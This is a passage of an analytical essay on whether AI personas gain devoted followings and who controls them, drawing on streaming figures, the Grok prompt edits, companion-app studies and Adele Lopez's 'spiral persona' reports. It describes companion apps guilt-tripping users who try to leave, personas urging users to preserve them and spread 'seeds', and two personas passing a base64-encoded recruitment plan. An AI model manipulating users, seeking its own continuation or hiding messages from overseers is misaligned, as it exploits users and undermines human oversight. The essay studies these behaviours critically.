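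The show returned on 8 March. Three days later it had some 200,000 followers but only 1,000 to 1,500 viewers at a time. About nine months after the launch, its co-creator Skyler Hartle said in an interview for 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’* that it usually had 30 to 70. The characters once spent at least five days walking into a refrigerator before anyone fixed the fault, according to PC Gamer's *AI-driven perpetual Seinfeld falls into further ruin*. One viewer had counted an audience of 18 shortly before, but it was between 100 and 200 when PC Gamer looked, after news of the fault had brought some old fans back to pay their respects.

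Taken alone, these numbers are what the novelty view predicts. But Mismatch Media had also replaced the entire cast when the show came back, for reasons its creators said they could not reveal. Leo Borges, who opened each episode by writing his blog, replaced Larry. Viewers demanded Larry's return, as Kotaku Australia reported, and some fans streamed a version of the original show on Discord for a while. Hartle's colleague Brian Habersberger said that, for many viewers, "we murdered these characters, and we didn’t even give them a funeral." Hartle recalled hundreds of people who made fan art and talked about how much they loved individual characters. Others had written about the characters' former wives and old jobs.

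The show had lost nearly nine in ten viewers within days of its return, and either the month off air or the loss of Larry could explain that. The second fall, from more than 1,000 viewers to about 50, came when the show was already back on air with its new cast. Boredom is the most likely reason, but people may have been bored with Leo Borges rather than with AI comedy. The few hundred devoted fans Hartle remembered would have been a small part of the audience, so they could have grieved while most viewers were indifferent.

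### The Velvet Sundown and Xania Monet

The Velvet Sundown, a rock band with a 1970s sound, released its first album on 5 June 2025. Within about five weeks its songs had 6 million streams, worth almost $24,000 in royalties, according to Times of San Diego's *The Velvet Sundown* (2025). The band had nearly 1.5 million monthly listeners by late July. Spotify counts a monthly listener as anyone who has played an artist at least once in the past 28 days, so hearing a single song on a long playlist is enough.

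Playlists seem to have supplied much of this audience. Can't Get Much Higher's *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?* found the band's songs scattered among hits by Creedence Clearwater Revival and the Rolling Stones in a playlist called "Vietnam War Music". The playlists that carry its music have 5.6 million followers in total, according to Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists*. Dividing the early streams by the monthly listeners gives an average of about four plays per listener. Louder's *The ‘popularity’ of an AI-generated rock band was inevitable* calls such listener numbers shallow and meaningless, which is harsh but probably right as far as devotion goes.

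The Velvet Sundown admitted in early July that its music was AI-generated. It had just over a million monthly listeners at the time, according to Stereogum's *The Velvet Sundown Confirm Their Music Is AI-Generated* (2025), and the number rose by almost half in the next three weeks. The hoax had become a news story, so many of the new listeners probably came to hear what a fake band sounded like. It is unclear how many stayed.

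Xania Monet is a better test, because her listeners have had longer to lose interest and her AI origin is publicly known. Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet, writes the lyrics and uses the music generator Suno to turn them into R&B songs. In January 2026 Monet had more than 1.3 million monthly listeners, according to Estado de Minas' *Conheça Xania Monet* (2026). In March, El País' *Xania Monet canta, pero no existe* (2026) still reported over a million in its headline. By September she had about 432,000, according to the music distributor RouteNote (2026). If these figures are correct, she lost two-thirds of her monthly audience in eight months.

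But people were still playing her songs. Her ballad "How Was I Supposed to Know?" had almost 12.5 million Spotify streams in early March and more than 16 million in August, an increase of about 700,000 a month. In November she won four prizes at the first AI Music Awards (Lawrence, 2026, *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards*). The voters were other AI musicians, so the prizes are evidence of her standing in that field, not of public opinion.

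Monet's listeners may also be responding partly to Jones, who based the ballad on losing her father when she was eight. Harrison, a former teacher who makes AI mash-ups of rock songs, has nearly four million followers, and Kapwing similarly concludes that having him as the act's human face seemed crucial to winning fans' loyalty. Both cases fit the view that people prefer humans, but also suggest that an AI act can satisfy that preference by keeping a person visible, as Vedal does on Neuro-sama's streams.

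### The arithmetic of retention

Suppose a persona loses a fraction *c* of its followers each month and gains *n* new ones. If it has *N* followers this month, it will have (1 − *c*)*N* + *n* next month. The total stops changing when losses equal gains, or *cN* = *n*, so the following settles at *n*/*c* whatever its starting size. A wave of publicity raises the total for a while, but only a higher *n* or a lower *c* raises the level where it settles.

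A hypothetical channel that has 100,000 subscribers and loses 20% of them each month needs 20,000 new subscribers a month to stay the same size. If it attracts only 5,000 a month, it will shrink towards 25,000. If it attracts none, it will halve in about three months, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512. The average subscriber stays for 1/0.2, or five, months. A persona can therefore look permanently popular while almost everyone who follows it soon leaves, as long as enough curious newcomers keep arriving.

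For the real cases we have only net changes, in which newcomers offset some of the people who left, so the true loss rates must be at least as high as these.

| Persona | What the figures count | Period | Average net fall per month | Time to halve at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lil Miquela | Instagram followers | April 2024 to October 2026 | 0.6% | About 10 years |
| Xania Monet | Monthly Spotify listeners | January to September 2026 | 13% | 5 months |
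| *Nothing, Forever* | Live viewers | March to autumn 2023 | 35–40% | About 6 weeks |

The order of the rows may reflect how each audience is counted more than anything about the characters, so it doesn't show that Miquela's fans are the most faithful. Instagram counts followers until they unfollow, Spotify drops listeners from its count after 28 days without a play, and a live stream stops counting viewers when they close the tab.

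The formula also assumes that every follower is equally likely to leave, which is surely false. If 90,000 of the 100,000 subscribers are curious and leave at 40% a month, while 10,000 are devoted and leave at 2%, then with no newcomers about 13,000 remain after six months and 8,000 after a year. By then the total has fallen by 92%, but nearly all of those who remain are devoted, and the monthly loss has dropped from 36% to about 3%. A collapse after the first burst of attention therefore shows that most people came out of curiosity, but we can't see whether there was a devoted core until the curve flattens.

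Neuro-sama's channel looks more like this second case. It kept a few thousand subscribers after its first record, then broke that record a year later. The audience for *Nothing, Forever* also held steady for a time, but at a few dozen viewers, some of whom had it on while they slept.

### Human acts fail too

These collapses would support the novelty view more strongly if human performers kept their audiences, but most human acts fail too. Most of the human streamers with the highest subscription peaks on Twitch later fell out of its top twenty, viral singers fade, and viewers abandon sitcoms. Comparing Miquela with Alex Cooper means comparing a character past her peak with one of the world's most successful podcasters.

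The fair comparison is between the survival rates of AI and human acts that started at a similar size. A researcher could take all the acts of both kinds that first reached, say, 100,000 monthly listeners in the same quarter, and record how many still had half of them after one year and after two. She would have to include forgotten acts and set a rule for acts that their owners ended. Meta, for instance, deleted its first official AI characters, whose run a PC Gamer headline called "humiliating", so we can't know how long a willing audience would have stayed with them. Survival analysts usually count such an act as surviving until its removal and leave it out of later calculations.

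None of the figures for Miquela, Monet or *Nothing, Forever* comes from a comparison like this, and studies of trust and purchase intention can't replace one. In *Real Talk, Virtual Faces*, Chaudhry (2026) compares audience comments on matched pairs of virtual and human influencers, but does not attribute any difference to virtuality, because even matched pairs may differ in content, audience and platform. Spotify is better placed than most to attempt the comparison, because it reviews whether listeners have sought an artist out over a sustained period, rather than in a single spike, before giving the artist its new verification badge.

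If people come because an AI performer is new, each one should find it harder to draw a crowd than the last. That had not happened in music by the middle of 2026. Eastern Eye's *Global music streaming hits 5.1 trillion in 2025* (2026) reports that The Velvet Sundown was followed by Monet, with 125 million streams worldwide in 2025, and the country act Breaking Rust, whose song "Walk My Walk" topped a Billboard sales chart that November. By July 2026, Enlly Blue, a 1950s-style blues act, had more than 95 million streams on Spotify. Curiosity about AI is unlikely to explain all of this. Playlists might, but listeners who hear a song that way and never learn the singer's name are hardly followers.

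## The view that the following belongs to whoever runs the persona

Even an audience that stays may give the persona no power of its own. A human star can bargain with her manager because she can refuse to perform, or leave and take some of her fans with her. Lil Miquela and Aitana López can do neither. Other people hold the computers, accounts and legal rights that their posts depend on, and can rewrite the personas, sell them or switch them off. On this view, Lu's 9.7 million followers are an asset of Magazine Luiza, much as its shops are, and a persona's influence belongs to its owner.

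The view is compatible with a large, devoted following and with everything that Neuro-sama's fans told Ye and colleagues. If their affection is real, then on this view it gives Vedal more influence.

### Four layers of control

A persona stays available to its followers only if someone maintains four things, and a different company may control each one.

| Layer | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Example |
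|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its servers | The developer, or the firm that hosts the model | Within hours | xAI rewrites the instructions for its chatbot Grok |
| Rights in the name, face and voice | The rights holder, who can sell, recast or retire the character | On the day a sale closes; a recasting takes weeks | The sale of Lil Miquela's maker |
| The platform account | The platform | At once | Twitch suspends *Nothing, Forever* |
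| The payment channel | The subscription site, or the payment firm behind it | New payments could stop at once; money already paid out is harder to recover | Fanvue collects Aitana López's subscriptions |

The speed in the last row is a guess from how subscription sites work, since Fanvue has not cut López off.

Even Vedal, who built Neuro-sama himself, depends on Twitch for her main channel and her subscriptions. But a persona itself has none of this power, however many companies share it, unless someone gives the persona a cryptocurrency wallet or legal trust that the owner can't empty.

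### The sale of Lil Miquela

In October 2021 Dapper Labs, which sold digital collectibles such as NBA Top Shot, bought Brud, the start-up behind Lil Miquela. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Dapper paid entirely in equity, according to CoinDesk's *Dapper Labs Acquires Influencer Platform Brud, Launches Unit Focusing on DAOs* (2021). Investors had valued Brud at over $125 million two years earlier, according to the industry site Virtual Humans' *Brud, creators of Miquela, have been acquired by DapperLabs*. Miquela had 3 million Instagram followers at the time of the sale, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Welcome to the Future*. Brud's owners could transfer control of the character to Dapper without her followers' consent.

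Brud's valuation is not a reliable measure of what those followers' devotion was worth, because the buyer also valued Brud's staff. Dapper Labs' *The Future of [X] is Decentralized*, the buyer's own announcement, praises them as "expert community builders" and puts them in charge of a new unit to promote decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote on decisions with digital tokens. Brud's chief executive, Trevor McFedries, was to find ways of turning creators and users into owners. If he had done this with Miquela, her fans might have had a say in what she did, but she would still have been an instrument, controlled by a large group instead of a company.

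Miquela's followers don't seem to have minded the change of shareholders much, probably because she kept the same face and account. Her following fell from 3 million to 2.6 million by April 2024, or about 0.5% a month, and she went on losing followers at roughly that rate afterwards. Her case shows only that a following can pass to a new owner when followers see no change.

### Rewriting Grok by morning

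Changing what a persona tells its followers is a harder test. Elon Musk controls both xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, and X, the platform where Grok answers users in public. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his.

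Much of this control works through Grok's standing instructions, or system prompt, which xAI can edit in minutes without new training. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Users soon noticed that its answers leaned right, and Fortune (2025) reported one in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

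Musk could change Grok's politics overnight, but he couldn't control every answer. The New York Times measured the shift with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper in effect recreated older versions of Grok by using xAI's system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

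Two episodes that year suggest that the owner does not always decide what the persona says. On 14 May, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning. xAI also said that the change had bypassed its review process and that the company had reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If these explanations are true, whoever could edit the prompt had power over Grok's audience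 for a few hours.

The second episode began over the 4 July weekend, when xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI blamed outdated code that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The hate speech lasted 16 hours, according to *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025). If xAI's explanation is right, strangers on X were partly steering its chatbot. But xAI did stop the posts, so the episode is a better fit for the view that owners can end what a persona does than for the view that they direct all of it.

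All of this concerns what Grok said, and the Times's test couldn't show whether the new answers changed any reader's mind. Many people also use Grok because it is convenient, without being devoted to it. An owner who can control what a persona says can reach its audience, but how useful that is depends on how much the audience trusts the persona.

### Attachment as a product

The view becomes stronger if the owner creates the devotion as well as taking advantage of it. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion app companies do this. They draw on political economy, which studies who profits from a product and how that shapes its design. Users want to feel less lonely, but the company earns more from a user who stays dependent on the app than from one who has recovered and left. Muldoon and Parke call this conflict the engagement-wellbeing paradox.

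They describe three ways it works. The app constantly affirms users who confide in it, which makes it harder to give up. Its developers have "absolute control" over the relationship, because they can change the companion's looks, personality and prices without asking the user. And the companion may replace friends instead of supplementing them, so the user loses practice with people. Sales techniques build on the attachment. Some users received an audio message they had to pay to hear, with a note saying it felt "a bit intimate" to send one for the first time.

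Muldoon and Parke's article is theoretical, and its main weakness is that a motive to make people dependent doesn't show that companies succeed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmest chatbot put people off. Muldoon and Parke also leave out virtual influencers and general-purpose chatbots, whose makers have different incentives, so their argument fits Jack much better than it fits Miquela or GPT-4o. However, their account of who can alter the relationship is hard to fault.

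In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) describes how companies market attachment to AI companions. Character.AI advertised "AI that feels alive", and Replika's website promises a companion "who cares" and is "always on your side". Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, said on a podcast that there were "billions of lonely people" and called this "a very, very cool problem". Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, said the best way to sustain usage was to prey on people's desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". Claypool objects in particular to companies claiming "unilateral authority" to modify a companion after the user has become attached.

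Public Citizen campaigns for tighter regulation, and much of Claypool's evidence of harm comes from lawsuits and press investigations, but the marketing slogans are the companies' own. His figures also suggest that companion apps have so far been a modest business. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 that earned revenue and expected them to take in just over $120 million in 2025, or about $360,000 each on average. The larger sums have gone to the people who own the technology. In 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to rehire Character.AI's founders and license their technology, in a deal that included neither the characters that users loved nor the users themselves as parties.

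### What companions reply to "goodbye"

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that apps manipulate users' feelings. The study first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11% and 23% of conversations in three data sets contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in the longest ones. A company can therefore often detect when a user, especially a keen one, is about to leave.

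They then had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the companion's answer was manipulative. They counted an answer as manipulative if the companion called the exit premature, offered a reward for staying, claimed to be hurt, pressed for a response, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

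| App | Manipulative answers | Shows adverts | Sells extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31%.

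De Freitas and colleagues infer that the behaviour is built in, since it appeared after only four exchanges. Flourish showed none of it, which they take as a sign that a company's aims matter. But Chai shows adverts and sells extras, as PolyBuzz does, and the behaviour was less than a quarter as common there, so the business model can't be the whole explanation. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A jealous boyfriend who won't let the user go may act that way because a fan wrote him so, though the company still decides whether to allow it.

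To test whether such answers work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. People who got the polite goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60. The other four lines led to between 0.93 and 1.59 messages. De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. That is fair for messages, but the most effective line kept people for only 98 seconds, compared with 16 after the polite goodbye.

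People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger explained some of the replies to the other lines. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving. When Jessie begged one of them to stay, saying it existed only for them, the person answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". In a later experiment, the manipulative answers made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, and needy or coercive lines had the strongest effect.

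These people were strangers to Jessie, and someone who has talked to a companion for two years might react quite differently. Still, the result is a problem for the view that owners manufacture devotion. The owner could hold people's attention for another minute, but lost some of their goodwill by doing so. If attention and loyalty can move in opposite directions, controlling people's attention doesn't guarantee their loyalty.

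### The revolt over Kizuna AI's voice

Kizuna AI, a VTuber who played an artificial intelligence, is an example of an owner using its rights in full. A human voiced her, so the case is about owning a character, whatever produces its speech. Activ8, a Japanese company, held all the rights to the character and kept the profits, according to Suan's *Performing Virtual YouTubers* (2021). The actress, Nozomi Kasuga, owned no part of the character, and Activ8 had not confirmed that she was the voice.

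In May 2019 the channel began a series of ten short videos in which Kizuna AI made copies of herself. At first Kasuga seems to have voiced all four versions. By the end, two of the copies had other voices but the same face and body. Anime News Network (2019) counted a Chinese-speaking Kizuna AI, who appeared on 30 June, as the fifth. By then the original voice was appearing less often, and one of the new voices had taken over in commercials. Fans in several countries concluded that Activ8 was replacing the woman who had made the character famous. Many unsubscribed, and Suan describes a significant dip in popularity.

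Activ8's chief executive, Takeshi Osaka, defended the copies in an open letter to fans, *致Kizuna AI粉丝们的一封信*. He argued that nobody has one true self, since each of us is a different person with a child than in formal company, and that the new versions were likewise sides of Kizuna AI. The argument is respectable as philosophy, but it didn't persuade the fans. Activ8 put small marks on the copies' heads to tell them apart, then gave them different costumes, and eventually redesigned two of them completely and moved them to their own channel.

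In April 2020 a new company, Kizuna Ai Co., took over the character. It named Kasuga as the voice and made her an adviser (Anime News Network, 2020). The anger then died down. Activ8 had reported a deficit of 675 million yen (about $6.1 million) in 2019, which gave it another reason to reorganise but also made losing subscribers more damaging.

So the fans won better treatment for Kasuga and got the copies sidelined, but the company kept control of the character. In February 2022 the company announced that it would archive the videos on a channel with over 3 million subscribers and keep the social media accounts almost silent, according to Anime News Network (2022). Kasuga left her post as adviser when her contract expired, and Osaka said he hoped to keep working with her as a voice provider, Anime Corner reported.

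### A limit on ownership, or only unhappy customers?

A defender of the instrument view can accept all of this. Owning something doesn't guarantee that customers will like what the owner does with it. A newspaper that changes its politics may lose readers, but nobody concludes that the readers own the newspaper. Kizuna AI's fans made one decision less attractive to the company, which was still free to make it but chose another.

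The cost of a revolt depends mainly on who takes part. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use. At that rate, someone who chats for 93 minutes a day, the highest average that Claypool gives for Character.AI, would bring in about $17 a year, and losing 10,000 such users would cost the company about $170,000 a year. One subscriber to Aitana López pays €180 a year. An owner can therefore ignore many angry free users more easily than a much smaller number of angry subscribers. An owner like Musk, who may want Grok to spread certain opinions as well as make money, can also choose to accept losing some users.

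However, unlike most products, a persona is partly defined by its fans, and this limits ownership. Suan, drawing on the critic Yūki Nanba, points out that fans' drawings, animations and jokes gradually establish a shared idea of who a VTuber is, which neither the actress nor the company controls. The four layers don't include this shared idea. Activ8 had the right to declare that the new voices were Kizuna AI, but it couldn't make the fans agree, so their affection didn't transfer to the new voices. The fans who streamed their own version of *Nothing, Forever* after its makers replaced Larry also refused to accept a change. An owner has the exclusive right to propose changes to the character, and it keeps the following as long as fans accept them.

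That is more than ordinary customer pressure, but at most it lets followers refuse to recognise a new version. They can't make the owner bring back the old one. Their position may be weaker when the character really is an AI. Kizuna AI's fans could side with the performer, Kasuga, who could have refused to go on and left Activ8 without a voice the fans accepted. An AI persona has no performer who can quit, and its owner can usually store the earlier version and restore it if the protest grows, perhaps for a fee. OpenAI first responded to the campaign for GPT-4o by restoring the model for paying users.

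## The view that devotion can become power no owner directs

An owner can rewrite, store or switch off a persona that runs on its own servers, but it has much less control over one that users have written down and are passing around. On this view, devotion could therefore produce power that nobody directs. Followers keep a character going and introduce it to other people, so it spreads even if its owner, its followers and the model behind it never planned that.

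Language models can produce a huge variety of characters. If a few of these happen to lead users to save their descriptions, post their writings and protest when a company removes them, those few should become more common than equally charming characters that don't have this effect. Chain letters spread in the same way. Letters that include a request to send copies to ten friends stay in circulation while others are thrown away, so most surviving letters include one, even if nobody intended that result.

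This argument requires each new copy to resemble the character it came from, since otherwise a successful character would have no successors. The characters must also gain helpers at least as fast as they lose them. The argument doesn't require the model to have aims or the users to be foolish.

### Adele Lopez and the spiral personas

The main evidence is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). To find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic, she looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand so that an AI couldn't sabotage the research. She found some psychosis, but more often a user believed that a named character had woken up inside ChatGPT, and posted on its behalf. These characters shared an obsession with spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, so she called them spiral personas.

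In a typical case, a Reddit user, sometimes posting from a long-dormant account, reported in April 2025 that an AI, nearly always GPT-4o, had "awakened". In May the user introduced the persona on forums about AI sentience with a manifesto the model had written. The user's earlier interests faded, and the pair began signing posts as a "dyad", often describing themselves as lovers or friends. In June many pairs started a project, such as a website, a new forum or a campaign. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's follow-up from March 2026, estimates that about 30% of cases reached this stage.

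By July some accounts posted almost nothing except the model's text, and users pasted messages back and forth so their personas could talk to each other. One user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". The activity slowed in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. Real cases were less tidy, and Lopez says she ordered the stages partly to make the story easier to follow.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have wanted any of it. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, so she suspects that OpenAI's 27 March update caused the rise. The memory feature of 10 April and the notoriously flattering version of late April came too late to have started it, though users said memory helped.

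Users published "seeds" to convert others. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on ChatGPT 5, which these users considered less receptive. A "spore" describes one persona in enough detail for a user to call it up again, possibly on another company's model. Most spores were for private use.

In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a standard code that writes text as letters and digits few people can read. By then their users were probably just copying and pasting the messages. Lopez decoded them and found rules against violence, followed by a plan for recruiting people. The plan, part of which CivAI reproduces, called for three short posts and one Reddit comment a day and two longer articles a week, and gave recruits job titles such as "Glyph Seeder". It is the most striking sign of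 intent in her material, but a language model can easily write a marketing plan for a fictional movement, and the plan alone doesn't show that a campaign followed.

Other pairs campaigned for AI rights. One "AI Bill of Rights" on Reddit listed rights to existence, autonomy, memory and continuity, and refusal. Lopez is more comfortable with this than with the other projects, because it is mostly honest and often matches something the user already believed. Continuity matters most to these personas, which describe the end of a chat as an "ache". She takes this seriously as a possible sign of feeling, because she knows of no human experience or science-fiction convention the models could be copying. But machines that dread losing their memories are fairly common in fiction. And whether or not a persona feels anything, it will be preserved more often if it asks its user to preserve it.

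Her evidence has serious limits. She was a single observer reading public posts, and she had few transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the model first brought up spirals. She lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group. Public posts also overrepresent personas whose users like to post. If most awakened personas stayed in private chats and asked for nothing, she would have missed them and overestimated how often awakened personas recruit.

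There is no base rate either. Lopez mentions that ChatGPT had 190 million daily users. Even 10,000 dyads, a high guess at how many she could have seen, would be one user in 19,000.

Still, a rare phenomenon can show that undirected power is possible. The spiral users acted on text that no person had written or approved. It is less clear that they defied the owner. According to CivAI, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals by March 2026. The rest continued, but OpenAI had quickly restored GPT-4o, so it had hardly tried to stop them. They also had little effect outside their own forums, because moderators elsewhere soon removed their posts. The exception is the campaign to restore GPT-4o. An OpenAI employee known as roon received many pleas to bring it back and noticed that a lot of them were "clearly written by 4o".

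### Parasites and altruists

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user it depends on, and thinks most spiral personas do this, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. She thinks they could be friends with ordinary wishes, or the first clumsy attempt at a takeover, but that the parasitism most likely emerged without anyone intending it.

The best objection came from a commenter who asked what the users themselves believed. If they thought a sentient being was in trouble, posting strange texts on its behalf was a kind of humanitarian aid. They may have been wrong, but it isn't mysterious that people help someone they believe is suffering. The commenter compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build large halls to read it aloud in, which leaves out that Christians think the text is true.

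Lopez replied that many users did act from altruism and curiosity, and that some of these relationships were simply unusual friendships. But she also thought the personas had given users an inflated sense of their importance as early members of a new era. She argued that a persona could be parasitic even if its users meant well, just as an ant infected with the cordyceps fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, though the fungus would still be a parasite. Another commenter defended her approach on the grounds that successful personas will claim to be sentient and to deserve rights, whether or not those claims are true. The objector answered that we can't predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to spread them.

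The objector seems right about prediction, and Lopez seems right about harm. Her evidence can't show that the personas made users feel important, since people who already felt overlooked may have been the most receptive. Users' beliefs matter a great deal to the question of power. Neuro-sama's fans know she is an AI and like her anyway. A spiral user who works for a persona because they believe it is sentient has a reason to stop on learning that it isn't. Lopez reports that users most often recovered after the persona told too blatant a lie, and one of them posted an apology for everything they had claimed. Devotion that depends on such a belief can produce a lot of unpaid work, but it may end very quickly.

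### Douglas's theory of parasites

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* tries to derive predictions from the comparison with parasites. He thinks the replicator, the thing that makes copies of itself, is an underlying pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, rather than the persona. He treats the persona as a symptom of that pattern, much as a cough is a symptom of a cold.

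So we can't judge the pattern by how nice the persona is. A persona may sincerely want peace and companionship while the pattern behind it exhausts one user after another. The persona might even suffer, or appear to, because personas that suffer get more help. Douglas doesn't think this justifies ignoring what personas say about their welfare, but he thinks we should be cautious even when they mean well.

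He then borrows a central idea from parasitology. A parasite that takes more from its host can make more copies of itself, but those copies are lost if the host dies before passing them on. How much a parasite can harm its host and still spread therefore depends on how it passes between hosts.

| Route | How a persona would travel | Harm to users that the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Long relationship | The same user returns for weeks or months | Low, because the user has to keep functioning |
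| Evangelism | The user posts seeds and starts forums | Higher, though a visibly unwell user persuades fewer people |
| Training data | Future models learn from texts the user put online | Highest, because the user is no longer needed after uploading them |
| From AI to AI | Models exchange messages or code | Unclear, because nothing selects against harming people |

Biologists usually write the trade-off as

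R₀ = β(α) / (μ + α + γ).

R₀ is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when almost nobody else is infected. The parasite spreads if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Virulence, α, is the extra rate at which the parasite kills its hosts. An infected host infects others at rate β(α), which rises with virulence. Hosts die of other causes at rate μ and recover at rate γ. An infection therefore lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) on average, and the formula multiplies this duration by the transmission rate.

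This is only an analogy for personas, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. α could be the rate at which a persona burns out its users, γ the rate at which users stop believing in it, and μ the rate at which they leave for unrelated reasons. Suppose μ + γ is 0.2 a month and β(α) is the square root of α. A gentle persona with α = 0.05 has an R₀ of about 0.9 and slowly disappears, as does a ruinous one with α = 0.8. A persona with α = 0.2 has an R₀ of about 1.1 and spreads.

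With these assumptions, the most successful virulence equals μ + γ. If a company made users leave four times as fast, every persona would fall below 1, but the gentle ones would decline the most, because harming users less does little to keep them if they will soon leave anyway. The formula doesn't cover the training-data route, where a manifesto can keep reaching new models long after its user has quit.

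CivAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the fraction's denominator. If half of the tracked accounts stopped within seven months, at a steady rate, about a tenth of those remaining stopped each month. To keep the numbers level, each user would then have had to convert one other person about every ten months. That is a low rate, but it is unclear whether users reached it.

### How the predictions have fared

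Douglas expected distinct strains to develop within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to fast spread on Reddit or Discord. He wrote that it would count against his prediction if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if the same personas used several routes at once. Lopez's follow-up describes the same spirals and symbols as her first account, and dyads that mix seeds, spores, manifestos and forums. It retells much of her older material, so it might have missed a new strain. But nobody seems to have reported one since, and the prediction looks wrong so far.

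He also predicted that useful behaviours, such as seeking continuity, demanding rights and spreading seeds, would persist, while arbitrary decorations like the alchemical symbols would drift. The behaviours did persist, but he made the prediction after Lopez had described them. The symbols had not noticeably changed by March 2026.

His third prediction was that if companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would appear within months. Instead, the personas seem to have declined after GPT-4o was withdrawn. CivAI reports that some users moved their personas to Gemini, Grok, Claude and other models, but a commenter on Douglas's post observed that new cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. The prediction is difficult to refute, though, because a well-disguised persona would be hard to spot. The fourth prediction, that harm would split into very mild and very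 severe cases, is untested because nobody has measured the harm.

The same commenter offered a simpler explanation, in which no personality needs to travel from user to user. Vaguely spiritual text holds some people's attention, and training rewards a model for holding attention, so the model learns to write such text whenever a conversation drifts that way. Lopez's own findings fit this well. She reports that users were upset to find strangers with the same insights as their own AI, which suggests that the themes arose independently, and she later confirmed that GPT-4o would produce them without a seed.

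That is a serious problem for the view that personas spread by themselves. Personas produced by the same model can resemble each other without any being copied from another. If most spiral personas came directly from GPT-4o, OpenAI controlled the supply even though it hadn't meant to create it. The seeds and spores show that copying was possible, but it was probably a minor source of new cases.

Douglas accepts that the comparison has weaknesses. Companies can reshape the environment in which personas spread, and a model, unlike a tapeworm, can reason about how to persuade people. He thinks selection would still account for much of how personas become good at spreading, just as people improved their ways of preparing food for centuries without knowing why they worked. A commenter on his post points out that it was fortunate that GPT-4o was a closed model and that few of its devotees could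 have trained an open one to replace it. The next popular model may have weights that anyone can download, in which case its owner couldn't cut off access.

### Do agents look for an audience?

The spiral personas needed a user to paste their words into Reddit, but an AI agent, a program that lets a language model take actions by itself, can post directly. Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened to such agents on 28 January 2026. Officially, people could only watch. Within days, agents there were debating their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. If they did this without prompting, AI personas seek followings of their own accord.

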